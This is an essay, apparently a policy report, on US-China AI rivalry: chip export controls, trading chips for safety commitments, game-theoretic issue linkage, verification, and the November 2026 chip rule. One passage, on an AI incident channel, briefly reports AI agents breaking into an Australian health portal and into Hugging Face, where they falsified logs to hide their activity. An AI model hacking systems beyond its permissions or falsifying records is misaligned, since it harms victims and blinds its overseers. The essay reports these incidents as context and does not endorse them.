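The gap looks much smaller in *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, a recent Straits Times article reporting Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind in October. That figure comes from a single benchmark, LiveBench, where the best American model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's scored 81.1. A two-point difference is weak evidence of how long the gap would take to close, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. The evidence seems to support an estimate of six to nine months for late 2026.

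None of these figures measures the effect of the controls. Suppose the gap is seven months. If it would be one month without the controls, they account for six of the seven. If it would be five months anyway because of American companies' money and experience, the controls account for two. Mallaby concludes from the small gap that the policy has failed, while McGuire thinks China might have caught up without the controls.

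McGuire bases his argument on China's shortage of computing power. He expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. In the podcast he put Huawei's output at about 4% of Nvidia's, on generous assumptions. He expects the shortage to hurt more over time because each generation of models needs more computing power. He thinks tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Chinese companies also say they are short of computing power.

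China's models are only months behind despite its low chip production, partly because the 2% covers only chips made in China, and Chinese companies have also bought, smuggled and rented American ones. They are widely believed to have used distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one), although several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. They have also learned to use chips more efficiently. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek's savings in memory use as the kind of advance that does not depend on the best chips.

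These explanations have different implications for *d*. If access to American chips explains most of China's progress, controls without loopholes would slow it considerably, and lifting them would be dangerous. If distillation or efficiency explains it, more chips would do less to improve the best Chinese model, but they would still let China run many more copies of it, which test scores do not measure. Mallaby said in the podcast that putting AI to use quickly may matter more than a lead of three to six months. That weakens his case for selling chips, because large-scale use requires many of them.

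The November rule may give researchers better evidence, because it blocks much of the renting. Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. But the rule was only days old, and American companies were strengthening their defences against distillation in the same months. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

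The lead might also be temporary whatever the United States does. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* accepts that the controls have slowed China, but argues that it will still catch up, only later. In that case *d* is the harm from China getting a capability sooner, which is smaller than the harm from its getting one it would otherwise never have. McGuire would reply that an extra year's lead at the right time could be decisive.

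Officials would still have to decide how much a month of lead is worth. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that nobody had a clear answer and that the policies implied a larger lead is always better. An official who believes that will probably consider any *d* too large.

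### What the chips are worth to China

If the controls do little, lifting them also offers China little in return for safety commitments. Suppose China's gain of 6 is 2 from ordinary business uses and 4 from stronger AI, and the same improvement in Chinese AI gives the United States a *d* of 4. The table shows how the full package changes if the chips improve Chinese AI by less than that.

| Effect of the chips on Chinese AI | United States | China |
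|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | −1 |
| Half | +1 | +1 |
| Full | −1 | +3 |

With these numbers, China refuses the trade if the chips' effect on its AI is less than a quarter of its full size, and the United States refuses if it is more than three-quarters. Showing that the export controls don't work is therefore not enough to justify trading chips for safety commitments.

Beijing's conduct in 2026 suggests that it does not value the chips on offer very highly. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May they had bought none because Beijing objected, according to Brookings. MacCarthy argues that the authorities would rather use weaker Huawei chips for a while than depend permanently on the United States. Beijing might accept a better chip than the second-tier H200, but that chip would also come with a larger *d*.

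Chinese officials have nevertheless complained about the controls for years, often while discussing AI safety. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control and opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. After the Geneva meeting in 2024, the Chinese government said its delegation had taken a stern position on American restrictions. McGuire says the United States sent technical experts to that meeting, while China sent diplomats who complained about chips.

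The Chinese government responded to the November rule in much the same way. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the definition of national security and abusing export controls. Chinese officials describe the controls as an injustice that the United States should end anyway, so they have little reason to offer a safety commitment in exchange.

Some analysts think Beijing's main concern is what the US will do next. George Chen of The Asia Group said in Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push* that Beijing was watching for a shift from "strategic stability to strategic containment", a broader effort to hold back China's rise. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China needed to stop the "spiral" of new export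 controls.

If they are right, China might give more for a pause on new controls than for a shipment of H200s. Chips can't be recalled once they are shipped, but the United States could end a pause as easily as China could end its safety commitment. A pause would still carry some *d*, because Washington would give up the chance to widen its lead. It would also be hard to get approved in Washington at the moment. Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported that Bessent had spent months pushing for the new rule, and a spying scandal at Nvidia in November has led lawmakers to call for tighter controls.

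## Using trade ties to enforce safety promises

A government can get a safety promise in exchange for chips, tariff cuts or a pause on new controls, but no court can make the other side keep it. Each government's main reason to keep its word is the prospect of losing something it wants in later years. Linkage can increase that loss. If breaking a safety promise would also end a trade truce, each side has more reason to keep it.

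Trade ties can help enforce a safety agreement by giving each side something to lose after signing, whereas the extra issue in a one-off package deal makes the terms good enough to sign. Political scientists study this enforcement problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Two governments that face this situation only once have a clear incentive to cheat, but they may hold back if they expect to face it again, because cheating now could end later cooperation.

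McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, showed that when two players face several of these dilemmas at once, making their behaviour in one depend on what happened in another can sustain cooperation that would not be rational if each dilemma stood alone.

### When the threat is big enough

Suppose the United States and China have each made a trade promise and a safety promise, and decide every year whether to keep them. A government that breaks a promise gains that year, because the other side is still keeping its own promises. The other side then stops cooperating permanently, so the cheater loses the benefits of cooperation in every later year.

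Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a government puts on next year's results compared with this year's. Results two years away get a weight of δ², and so on. Added together, the weights on all future years come to δ/(1−δ). A government therefore keeps a promise if

**one-time gain from cheating ≤ δ/(1−δ) × loss per year**

In this invented example, a country that breaks the trade promise gains 2 and then loses 4 a year. If it breaks the safety promise, it gains 3 and then loses only 1 a year. The safety loss is small because withholding safety cooperation is a poor way to punish a country. If China stopped testing its models, the United States could stop sharing test results, but it would be unlikely to let American companies release dangerous models in retaliation.

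| Weight on the future | Trade promise alone (gain 2) | Safety promise alone (gain 3) | Both linked (gain 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.6 | future loss 6: holds | future loss 1.5: fails | future loss 7.5: holds |
| δ = 0.4 | future loss 2.7: holds | future loss 0.7: fails | future loss 3.3: fails |

The linked column compares the gain from breaking both promises with the loss of all cooperation, because a government that would lose it all for breaking one promise has no reason to keep the other. At δ = 0.6, the safety promise fails by itself, but the linked deal holds because the threat to trade is much larger than needed to enforce the trade promise. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, calls this surplus "slack enforcing power" and shows how governments can use it to enforce cooperation on another issue.

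The idea comes partly from research on price-fixing. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) asks when companies that meet in several markets find it easier to keep prices high. An airline that undercuts a rival on one route may face retaliation on every route they share. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) gives an example in which collusion needs a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.5 in one market and about 0.71 in another. If a price cut in either market ends collusion in both, a δ of about 0.62 is enough to sustain it in both.

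Linking two identical markets doesn't help companies collude if they can see each other's prices, because the threat of retaliation in each market is no stronger than necessary to prevent cheating. Tying one AI promise to another that is just as tempting to break would likewise help neither. The safety promise needs to be linked to an issue like trade, where the threat is stronger than necessary.

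### How linkage can destroy cooperation

At δ = 0.4, the trade promise holds by itself but the linked deal fails, because trade's surplus of 0.7 doesn't cover safety's shortfall of 2.3. If the governments insisted on linking the two, they would lose trade cooperation they could otherwise have kept. In this example, trade alone needs a δ of at least 1/3, the linked deal 1/2 and safety alone 3/4. Linkage therefore helps when δ is between 1/2 and 3/4 and does harm when it is between 1/3 and 1/2.

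Linkage causes this harm only if a breach on one issue must end cooperation on both. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão 2002; journal version 2005) shows that linkage never leaves two similar countries worse off if they can still respond to each breach issue by issue. At δ = 0.4, they would give up on the safety promise and keep trading. A law requiring the president to end the trade truce after any safety breach would remove that option.

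Even flexible linkage can reduce trade. In Limão's model, governments choose how far to cut tariffs, and deeper cuts make cheating more tempting. If they have already cut tariffs as far as they can trust each other to keep the cuts, the threat of losing trade is fully used to enforce them. Governments can then use that threat to enforce promises on a second issue only by accepting smaller tariff cuts. If the two issues are independent of each other, linkage strengthens cooperation on the one that is harder to enforce at the expense of the easier one. For the United States and China, that would probably mean more cooperation on AI safety and less trade.

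Limão points out that consumers who pay higher prices could oppose the linked deal, even if the country as a whole gains from it. American farmers and Chinese exporters would have the same objection.

*Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of linkage in an experiment where people played two repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, either both with one partner or each with a different partner. According to its online appendix, cooperation was possible in theory from δ = 0.11 in the easier game and 0.52 in the harder one, while linking the games made it possible in both from 0.38. This is the same pattern as in the trade and safety example.

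Playing both games with the same partner did not raise cooperation overall. An earlier version of the paper, by Montez, Laferrière and colleagues, reports that people often linked the two games. Linking helped them cooperate in both but made them less likely to cooperate in only one. A laboratory game is very different from a summit, but the result is a reason to doubt that linkage would add safety cooperation and leave trade unchanged.

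### If cheating might go unnoticed

So far we have assumed that each government always finds out when the other cheats. Suppose instead that one of them breaks its safety promise for a year, keeps its trade promise, and is caught with probability *q*. At δ = 0.6, it gains 3 from the breach and loses 7.5 if caught, so its expected loss is 7.5*q*. Linkage therefore deters the breach only if *q* is at least 0.4. Without linkage, it would lose only 1.5 even if it were sure to be caught, so no amount of monitoring would deter the breach.

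Cheating every year instead of once does not change this threshold if each year's breach carries the same risk. In practice, the risk would probably grow as more people learned of the cheating and evidence accumulated.

Late discovery also weakens the threat. If a one-year breach were certain to be discovered, but two years late, the loss would fall from 7.5 to 2.7, which is less than the gain of 3.

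A government can also wrongly conclude that the other side has cheated. Suppose this has a 10% chance of happening each year and ends all cooperation. Cooperation is then worth less, and honesty does less to protect it, because it may collapse even if both governments are honest. To deter a safety breach, the chance of catching it has to be about 56% instead of 40%.

Thomas studied the same problem among companies that cannot tell a rival's secret price cut from a fall in demand. In his example, each of two markets has a 1 in 4 chance of a bad result that ends collusion there. If the markets are separate, the chance that collusion ends in both is 1 in 16. If a bad result in either market ends collusion in both, the chance is 7 in 16.

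He also found that when companies can see everything in one market but little in another, frequent false alarms in the second can destabilise the first, so the companies do better to keep the two separate. Trade and AI safety are rather like those markets, because trade is easier to observe than compliance with safety promises.

### Soybeans and software

Trade promises are fairly easy to check. Governments publish their tariffs, and customs officers on both sides record shipments. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reported that Bessent said in September 2026 that China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans but falling short on other farm products. The two governments could still disagree about who was to blame for a shortfall, but they would have figures to refer to.

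A company that skips a safety test, or runs one and hides an alarming result, leaves no such record. The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers technology with both civilian and military uses, suggests how much this matters. It took effect in 1975 and has no formal inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union secretly went on developing biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The first senior scientist to defect did so in 1989, so the cheating lasted at least 14 years.

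Inspections work much better when there is something physical to inspect. Under the START I nuclear treaty, American and Russian inspectors could make short-notice visits to suspect sites. At certain facilities, they kept watch around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a treaty-limited item. But even an inspected country can hide things. An Iranian opposition group, not the international inspectors, revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002.

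Proposals for verifying AI agreements often start with chips because they are the most physical part of AI. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips could save occasional snapshots of a model during training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of its training. This might reveal a large secret training run, but it would not show whether a company had tested the finished model honestly.

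Companies and governments would also resist giving inspectors enough access. The United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it feared exposing its companies' proprietary information. AI companies have even more to protect, since a stolen model is ready to use.

The value of *q* therefore depends on the promise. If China promised that its companies would not publish the weights of their most capable models, anyone could see a breach as soon as a company posted them online, and *q* would be close to 1. It would be lower for a promise to test models before release, although American officials could run their own tests on any model they could get hold of. It might be close to zero for a promise about models that a military uses in secret, and no realistic threat to restrict trade would make up for that.

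Disputes over other issues can disrupt inspections. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation the following year, citing Western support for Ukraine. If the United States and China linked safety to trade, a quarrel over tariffs could end inspections when each had the most reason to suspect the other of cheating.

### A truce that expires in January

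The obvious threat is to end the trade truce. It dates from October 2025, when Trump and Xi met in Busan and suspended 24% tariffs on each other's goods, leaving 10% in place. It was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but they extended it to 10 January 2027. The truce already covers more than tariffs. According to Global Times' *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), China is suspending port fees on American ships and export controls on 16 American entities, while the United States is holding off on extending its export controls to the affiliates of companies on its restricted list.

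The expiry date matters because Limão defines δ as a government's ordinary weight on the future multiplied by the probability that the relationship will continue. If a government gives next year's results a weight of 0.9 and thinks the truce has a two-thirds chance of lasting the year, δ is 0.6 and the linked deal in the example holds. If it thinks the chance is only 45%, δ is about 0.4 and the deal fails. At that weight, the truce needs at least a 56% chance of surviving each year to support the safety promise.

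Short extensions help when a breach is easy to see, because a government that reviews the truce every two months can respond before the other side has gained much. They help far less with AI safety, where a breach might take years to detect.

The conduct of both governments also casts doubt on the threat itself. Bessent complained about farm purchases when he announced the extension. In early November, Greer pressed China for "concrete actions" on farm goods, rare earths and other critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (2026), and both sides then went ahead with the extension. Washington may have been sensible to tolerate a partial shortfall. But if it will not end the truce over missing farm purchases, which it can count, Beijing may doubt that it would end the truce over a suspected safety breach.

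The example assumes that cooperation ends for good after a breach. If the two sides resumed cooperation after two years, a government that broke both promises at δ = 0.6 would lose 4.8, less than its gain of 5. The suspension has to last at least three years to deter the breach. Limão acknowledges that governments may not carry out such a threat, because both would be better off resuming cooperation.

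### Leaders who will not be there

Trump's term ends in January 2029. Suppose a president in his position cared only about results while in office and broke both promises in 2027. He would gain 5 immediately and lose one year of cooperation, in 2028, which is a loss of only 4.5 even with a weight of 0.9 on that year. Beijing can make the same calculation. It also has to guess whether the next president would keep the deal, as Iran did before Trump abandoned the nuclear agreement. This problem is worse on the American side because Xi has no term limit.

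A known final year can undermine cooperation in earlier years as well. If neither side expects cooperation in the last year, neither can credibly threaten to withhold it then, so neither has a reason to cooperate the year before, and so on back to the start. Governments rarely behave this way, because parties and officials outlast individual leaders and nobody knows exactly when a relationship will end.

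Domestic politics can also add to the penalty. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann 1997) extended the model to cover dealings between a government and its own public. A breach abroad can then reduce a leader's support at home, and vice versa. If American farmers lost soybean sales because of a safety breach, the president's party might lose votes at the next election, even if the president had retired. Lohmann also identifies conditions under which governments do better to keep domestic and international issues apart. If the issues were linked, a fight in Congress over farm subsidies could cause an AI agreement to collapse.

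### Punishing what the incident channel reports

The new channel for AI incidents would work poorly if reports led to punishment. If the United States reported that an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese network, and China treated the report as proof of a breach and ended the truce, the United States would have little reason to report the next one. A linked deal would have to punish concealment without punishing honest reports, but concealment is harder to detect than an incident that has already caused damage.

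Some incidents would come out anyway because the victims would notice. VOA reported that Australia had traced a breach of a government health data portal to an OpenAI agent. But it also reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company might therefore not know at first what its own systems had done, and a government could fail to report an incident without meaning to hide it.

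The channel may be more useful for preventing false alarms. If Beijing suspected that Washington was behind an attack that an American company's agents had launched by accident, it could ask before retaliating. In the example, removing the 10% annual risk of a false alarm would cut the necessary chance of detection from 56% back to 40%. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, depending on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. Using that information as evidence in a tariff dispute would probably end the exchange.

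### Where the model may not fit

The evidence that linkage keeps governments to their agreements is thin. Poast's review, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, found only some suggestive case studies and a few indirect statistical tests. Much of the case for linkage as enforcement rests on the models, and some of their assumptions don't fit the United States and China well.

The models usually assume that each issue has the same payoffs every year. But the United States and China are both trying to depend less on each other, so the loss from ending trade may shrink. If it fell from 4 to 2 in the example, the linked deal would fail at δ = 0.6, because future losses of 4.5 would not outweigh a gain of 5. The gain from cheating on safety might also grow as AI becomes more powerful, and it might not be a one-time gain. If a few months without safety tests gave one country a lasting military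 lead, the other could not undo the damage by raising tariffs.

The example also adds the gains from the two breaches, as if neither affected the other. That is doubtful if the trade promise concerns chips, because a Chinese company that obtained forbidden chips would have a stronger model to release and so would gain more from skipping safety tests. Spagnolo shows that simultaneous cheating is more profitable when issues reinforce each other like this. If the gain from breaking both promises rose from 5 to 8, the linked deal would fail at δ = 0.6.

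Spagnolo's remedy is to give one of the issues to an independent agency, which would make it harder for a government to cheat on both at once. Neither the US nor China has done much to separate the issues this way. The US Commerce Department runs both the export controls and CAISI, which tests AI models for the government.

Finally, the models assume that both sides agree on what counts as cheating. Washington and Beijing have not even published matching accounts of their trade promises, and the understanding on military AI has no published text. A government can hardly threaten to end a trade truce over a broken promise that the two sides describe differently.

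## Withholding cooperation as pressure

The trade threats in the last section enforced existing promises, but a government can also use *coercive linkage*, threatening to withhold cooperation to get something new. It might refuse to hold AI talks, for example, until the other side changes its policy on Taiwan. Unlike turning down a package deal, which leaves a government where it was, turning down a coercive demand means losing something it already had or expected to have.

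Coercion can look attractive because a government that wins a concession with a threat does not have to give anything in return, whereas one that wins it by offering a tariff cut has to deliver the cut. The government making the threat has to carry it out, and bear the consequences, only if the other side refuses.

### How the threat works

Suppose China says it will suspend the AI dialogue unless the United States stops selling arms to Taiwan. In the earlier example, the United States lost 10 by stopping the sales and China gained 5. Suppose also that the dialogue is worth 2 to the United States and 1 to China. The United States would lose 10 by giving in and at most 2 by refusing, so it refuses. China then has to choose between suspending talks it values and admitting it was bluffing.

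A smaller demand might succeed. If China only wanted Washington to delay one shipment, at a cost of 1 to the United States, the Americans would do better to agree if they thought the chance of a suspension was more than half. In general, a threat works when

**cost of giving in < chance that the threatener follows through × value of what it would withhold**

How likely a government is to carry out a threat depends on what it would want to do after a refusal. Arthur Stein's *The Politics of Linkage* (1980) analyzes this with two-player games. Some governments would rather withhold cooperation once the other side has refused, so their threats are easy to believe. Others would hurt themselves by doing so and have to convince the other side that they would do it anyway. In the example, China would lose 1 by suspending the dialogue and the arms sales would continue, so it would suspend only if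 it gained more than 1 from looking firm at home or from making its next threat more believable.

Withholding cooperation also works better when the target cannot get the same thing elsewhere. China's export controls on rare earths and other minerals helped push Washington into backing down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, for instance, and American manufacturers could not quickly find other suppliers. No other country could replace China in an AI dialogue either, but ending the dialogue would have little effect on American companies.

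The side that cares less about the talks has the advantage. If the dialogue had no value to China, it would lose nothing by suspending it, and the threat to do so would be easy to believe. Each government therefore has a reason to appear indifferent to the talks and to avoid depending on anything they produce. An incident channel that both sides treat this way would be of little use in an emergency.

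### When an offer looks like weakness

A government could offer a concession on another issue instead of making threats, but *Signaling Difficulties with Linkage in Crisis Bargaining* (Morrow 1992) shows why this can backfire. In its model, neither side of a crisis knows how far the other is prepared to go. A government that offers something on a second issue to settle the first reveals that it is keen to avoid a confrontation, and its opponent may hold out for more. Some governments will therefore never make the offer, even when a trade would benefit both sides.

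If Washington offered chips in exchange for safety commitments, Beijing might conclude that Washington was frightened of Chinese AI and ask for better chips.

Trump's remarks about Taiwan in May 2026 carried a similar risk. After the Beijing summit, he said he was holding back a $14 billion arms sale to the island, that the decision "depends on China", and that the sale was "a very good negotiating chip". He didn't say what he wanted in return. *The Downside of Tactical Issue Linkage* (Drezner 2026) called this tactical linkage, and noted that Trump has always cared most about Chinese purchases of American goods and has been willing to give ground on security or human rights to get them. China learned that the arms sales were negotiable without having to threaten anything publicly.

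Drezner thinks tactical linkage can make sense for a country with leverage on many issues where the other side is vulnerable. Trump has used it that way with American allies, who rely on the United States for their defence. China is a harder target because it can retaliate by restricting mineral exports. Drezner points out that most American administrations since 1945, though not Nixon's, have preferred to negotiate each issue separately, under its own institutions and norms. He thinks this is the right approach where those institutions and norms work.

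### Arms control as a reward

Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, made the word "linkage" famous. When they took office in January 1969, the Soviet Union wanted to begin the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) on nuclear weapons. Nixon and Kissinger delayed the talks, hoping to get Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War and in the Middle East. The Soviet Union did not deliver a settlement in Vietnam, and Congress, the press and American allies all wanted the talks to start. The talks opened in November 1969.

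The delay gained the United States very little, and it gave American engineers ten more months to test missiles that could carry several warheads to separate targets. The SALT agreement of 1972 did not limit these warheads, and both sides went on to build thousands of them. An earlier start to the talks might not have prevented this, since neither military wanted to give the warheads up.

Linkage was more useful to Nixon in May 1972. Two weeks before he was due in Moscow to sign the SALT agreements, he mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The Soviet leaders protested but held the summit anyway. They wanted the arms agreements, American grain, and West German approval of a treaty recognising Europe's borders. These benefits gave Moscow good reasons not to retaliate, though they did not persuade it to force a settlement on North Vietnam.

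Congress then tried its own linkage with the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which became law in January 1975 and denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet Union rejected its trade agreement with the United States in response. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. The decline began before the law passed, so the amendment was not the only cause, but the public demand had made it humiliating for Moscow to give way.

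President Jimmy Carter inherited the argument over linkage. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, wanted to keep arms control separate from other disputes, while his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought Soviet conduct in Africa was destroying support for arms control. Carter signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, he asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty and stopped much of the US grain trade with the Soviet Union.

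Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989, and the Senate never approved the SALT II treaty. The US grain embargo was no more successful, because the Soviet Union bought grain from Argentina and other countries instead, and President Ronald Reagan lifted it in 1981. The treaty might have failed in the Senate even without the invasion, since many senators already opposed it. Both governments said they would keep broadly within its limits, and the United States did so until 1986. Shelving the treaty therefore had less effect than it might seem, because each side still had an interest in the other's restraint.

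### China's suspensions over Taiwan

In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded with eight measures that cancelled or suspended talks with the United States on military matters, drugs, crime and climate change. Because Pelosi had already left, the measures could only punish the visit or discourage another.

China's suspension of climate talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022 may have had some effect on the next Speaker's plans. Kevin McCarthy met Taiwan's president in California in 2023 rather than in Taipei. American policy on Taiwan did not otherwise change. Xi and Biden agreed in November 2022 to resume the talks, but a joint climate working group announced in 2021 only began its work after another agreement in November 2023. The suspension also deprived China of talks it had been using to present itself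 as a responsible power.

China also suspended arms control consultations with the United States in July 2024. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023, and China's foreign ministry announced that it would not discuss a second because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States approved further sales within months. The United States lost little in the short term, since American officials had complained that China hadn't responded to their proposals for reducing nuclear risks, but in the longer term it lost a chance to learn how China thinks about its growing nuclear arsenal.

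Beijing's 2024 suspension of arms control talks affected a subject close to AI but did not end the two governments' discussion of it. Four months later, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. A leader can agree to a one-sentence statement at a summit while his officials refuse to meet, but comparing test results for AI models would require the kind of regular specialist meetings that Beijing had suspended.

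None of these threats or suspensions changed the policy that prompted them. This record probably makes coercive linkage look less effective than it is, because a government that gives way to a private threat has good reason to hide it, so historians know much more about threats that failed. If Trump had quietly delayed the Taiwan arms sale instead of talking about it on television, people outside the two governments might never have known why.

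### A wider lead as leverage

McGuire instead proposes a dialogue that covers only AI safety and never export controls, alongside a "maximum pressure" campaign to close every loophole in the controls. He worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department during Trump's first term, and his argument relies heavily on the history of arms control. American and Soviet nuclear negotiations, he says, achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened both governments. Within nine months they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

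China's leaders have had no such scare, and Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude. The United States could loosen the controls and hope that China behaves well, wait for an AI disaster, or widen its lead until Beijing sees American AI as a profound threat. He thinks China would accept an agreement in the third case because even modest limits on American AI would make China safer. China would also be more likely to comply, since Washington could use its better models to detect cheating.

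McGuire's plan is not quite coercive linkage, because nothing China did in the dialogue would loosen the chip controls. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat needs an assurance: the target has to believe that it will escape the punishment if it complies. Under the plan, China's only reward for cooperating on safety would be limits on American AI, and it is hard to see why a United States with a two-year lead would accept those. Trump was already reluctant to add guardrails in September, when the lead was a matter of months.

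The nuclear history also supports McGuire less than he suggests. In 1962 the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles. It signed the hotline agreement and the test ban, but it also began a huge missile programme and accepted limits on missiles only in 1972, when it had caught up. China might likewise agree to an incident channel while it is behind but refuse any limit on its models until it has caught up.

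Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) argues that governments that expect to clash again are quicker to put economic pressure on each other but less willing to give in to it, because a concession now would weaken them in the next dispute. Allies give in more easily. By this reasoning, China would resist pressure over chips because it regards the United States as a long-term rival.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wants a lead for a different reason. In a May 2026 policy memo reported by Domino Theory, it argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush out products with less safety work, and both governments would hesitate to regulate "for fear of falling behind". A lead would therefore allow more time for safety work and regulation. McGuire argues that a lead would also let the United States choose the AI rules it thinks best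 and then press China to adopt them.

The argument is plausible as far as it concerns fear of China, but American companies also race each other. An American company with a close domestic rival would feel much of the same pressure to release early even if every Chinese laboratory were two years behind. Anthropic also competes with Chinese companies for customers, so it would profit from the policy it recommends. In Qian's interviews in Washington, nobody could say how large a lead would be enough, which suggests that officials might never feel far enough ahead to use the extra time for safety.

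### Triolo's reply

The consultant Triolo objected that Anthropic's memo did not explain how deeper safety cooperation would survive the "sharper competitive denial" it called for. He argued that publicly attributing Chinese progress to illicit copying and loopholes, as the memo did, "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Mallaby went further and called the export controls themselves "an act of aggression".

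Triolo objects both to the policy and to the way Anthropic justified it. Washington could tighten controls without accusing Chinese engineers of theft, but the controls alone could still do damage. Chinese officials might suspect that American questions about a model's dangerous abilities were meant to find out how well the controls were working. Specialists who answered those questions could get into trouble at home.

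McGuire and Triolo may also be discussing different kinds of cooperation. Fear of American AI might lead Chinese leaders to negotiate over limits, as McGuire hopes, while making Chinese laboratories less willing to share test results, as Triolo fears.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November, which restricts Chinese companies' rental of computing power abroad, was a rough test of this disagreement. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

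Under the rule, a supplier needs an American licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips, far fewer than a company needs to train a leading model. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts renting them to Chinese companies. Most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence too.

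According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department's press release said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule, which gives existing arrangements 90 days to comply. Bessent's Treasury was therefore running the AI dialogue and tightening the chip controls at the same time. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

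China objected the day after the announcement. Its foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion", although the rule made no demand that China could satisfy. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States "insist[ed] on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry mentioned withholding the AI dialogue.

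The next day, Xi gave Trump a rare airport welcome, and on 19 November the two leaders discussed AI. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, NDTV reported. Bessent came home with the understanding on military decisions. Xi said the two sides should manage disagreements they couldn't resolve immediately, to keep conflicts from escalating. Beijing's reaction was much milder than its response to Pelosi's visit, and it resembled the Soviet decision to receive Nixon in 1972.

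### Whether countermeasures followed

China had an easy way to retaliate within days. In December 2024, it had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the day after Biden tightened the chip controls. It suspended the ban during the 2025 truce, but only until 27 November 2026, so the ban would return unless the commerce ministry extended the suspension.

On 24 November, China extended its suspension of dual-use export controls on strategic metals. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quoted a Chinese trade researcher calling this "continued goodwill and flexibility". But the previous suspension had lasted a year and the new one runs only to 27 January 2027, so Beijing can soon threaten to reimpose the controls again. It also kept its ban on sales to American military users.

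On 30 November, China announced export controls on advanced robots. This looks more like a countermeasure, and The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) called it tit-for-tat, though in reference to July's American restrictions on robots, not the chip rule. The new controls apply to exports to every country, and AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* found that they largely exempt finished two-legged robots. Officials probably began drafting the controls' detailed thresholds for weight, speed, jumping distance and operating temperature well before 16 November.

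The next day, the commerce ministry was still protesting the chip rule, in a statement that also criticized American telecoms measures and sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. None of the measures China had announced by then was clearly a response to the rule.

Beijing had several reasons to wait. Chinese companies would not feel the full effect until the 90 days ran out in February, and American officials could still soften the rule by granting licences. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, blamed the rule on domestic pressure and rivalry between American departments. If Beijing saw it the same way, it had reason to keep on good terms with Trump. On 23 November,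 Trump also helped bring back Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict chip controls, as head of Nvidia.

### What the November case can show

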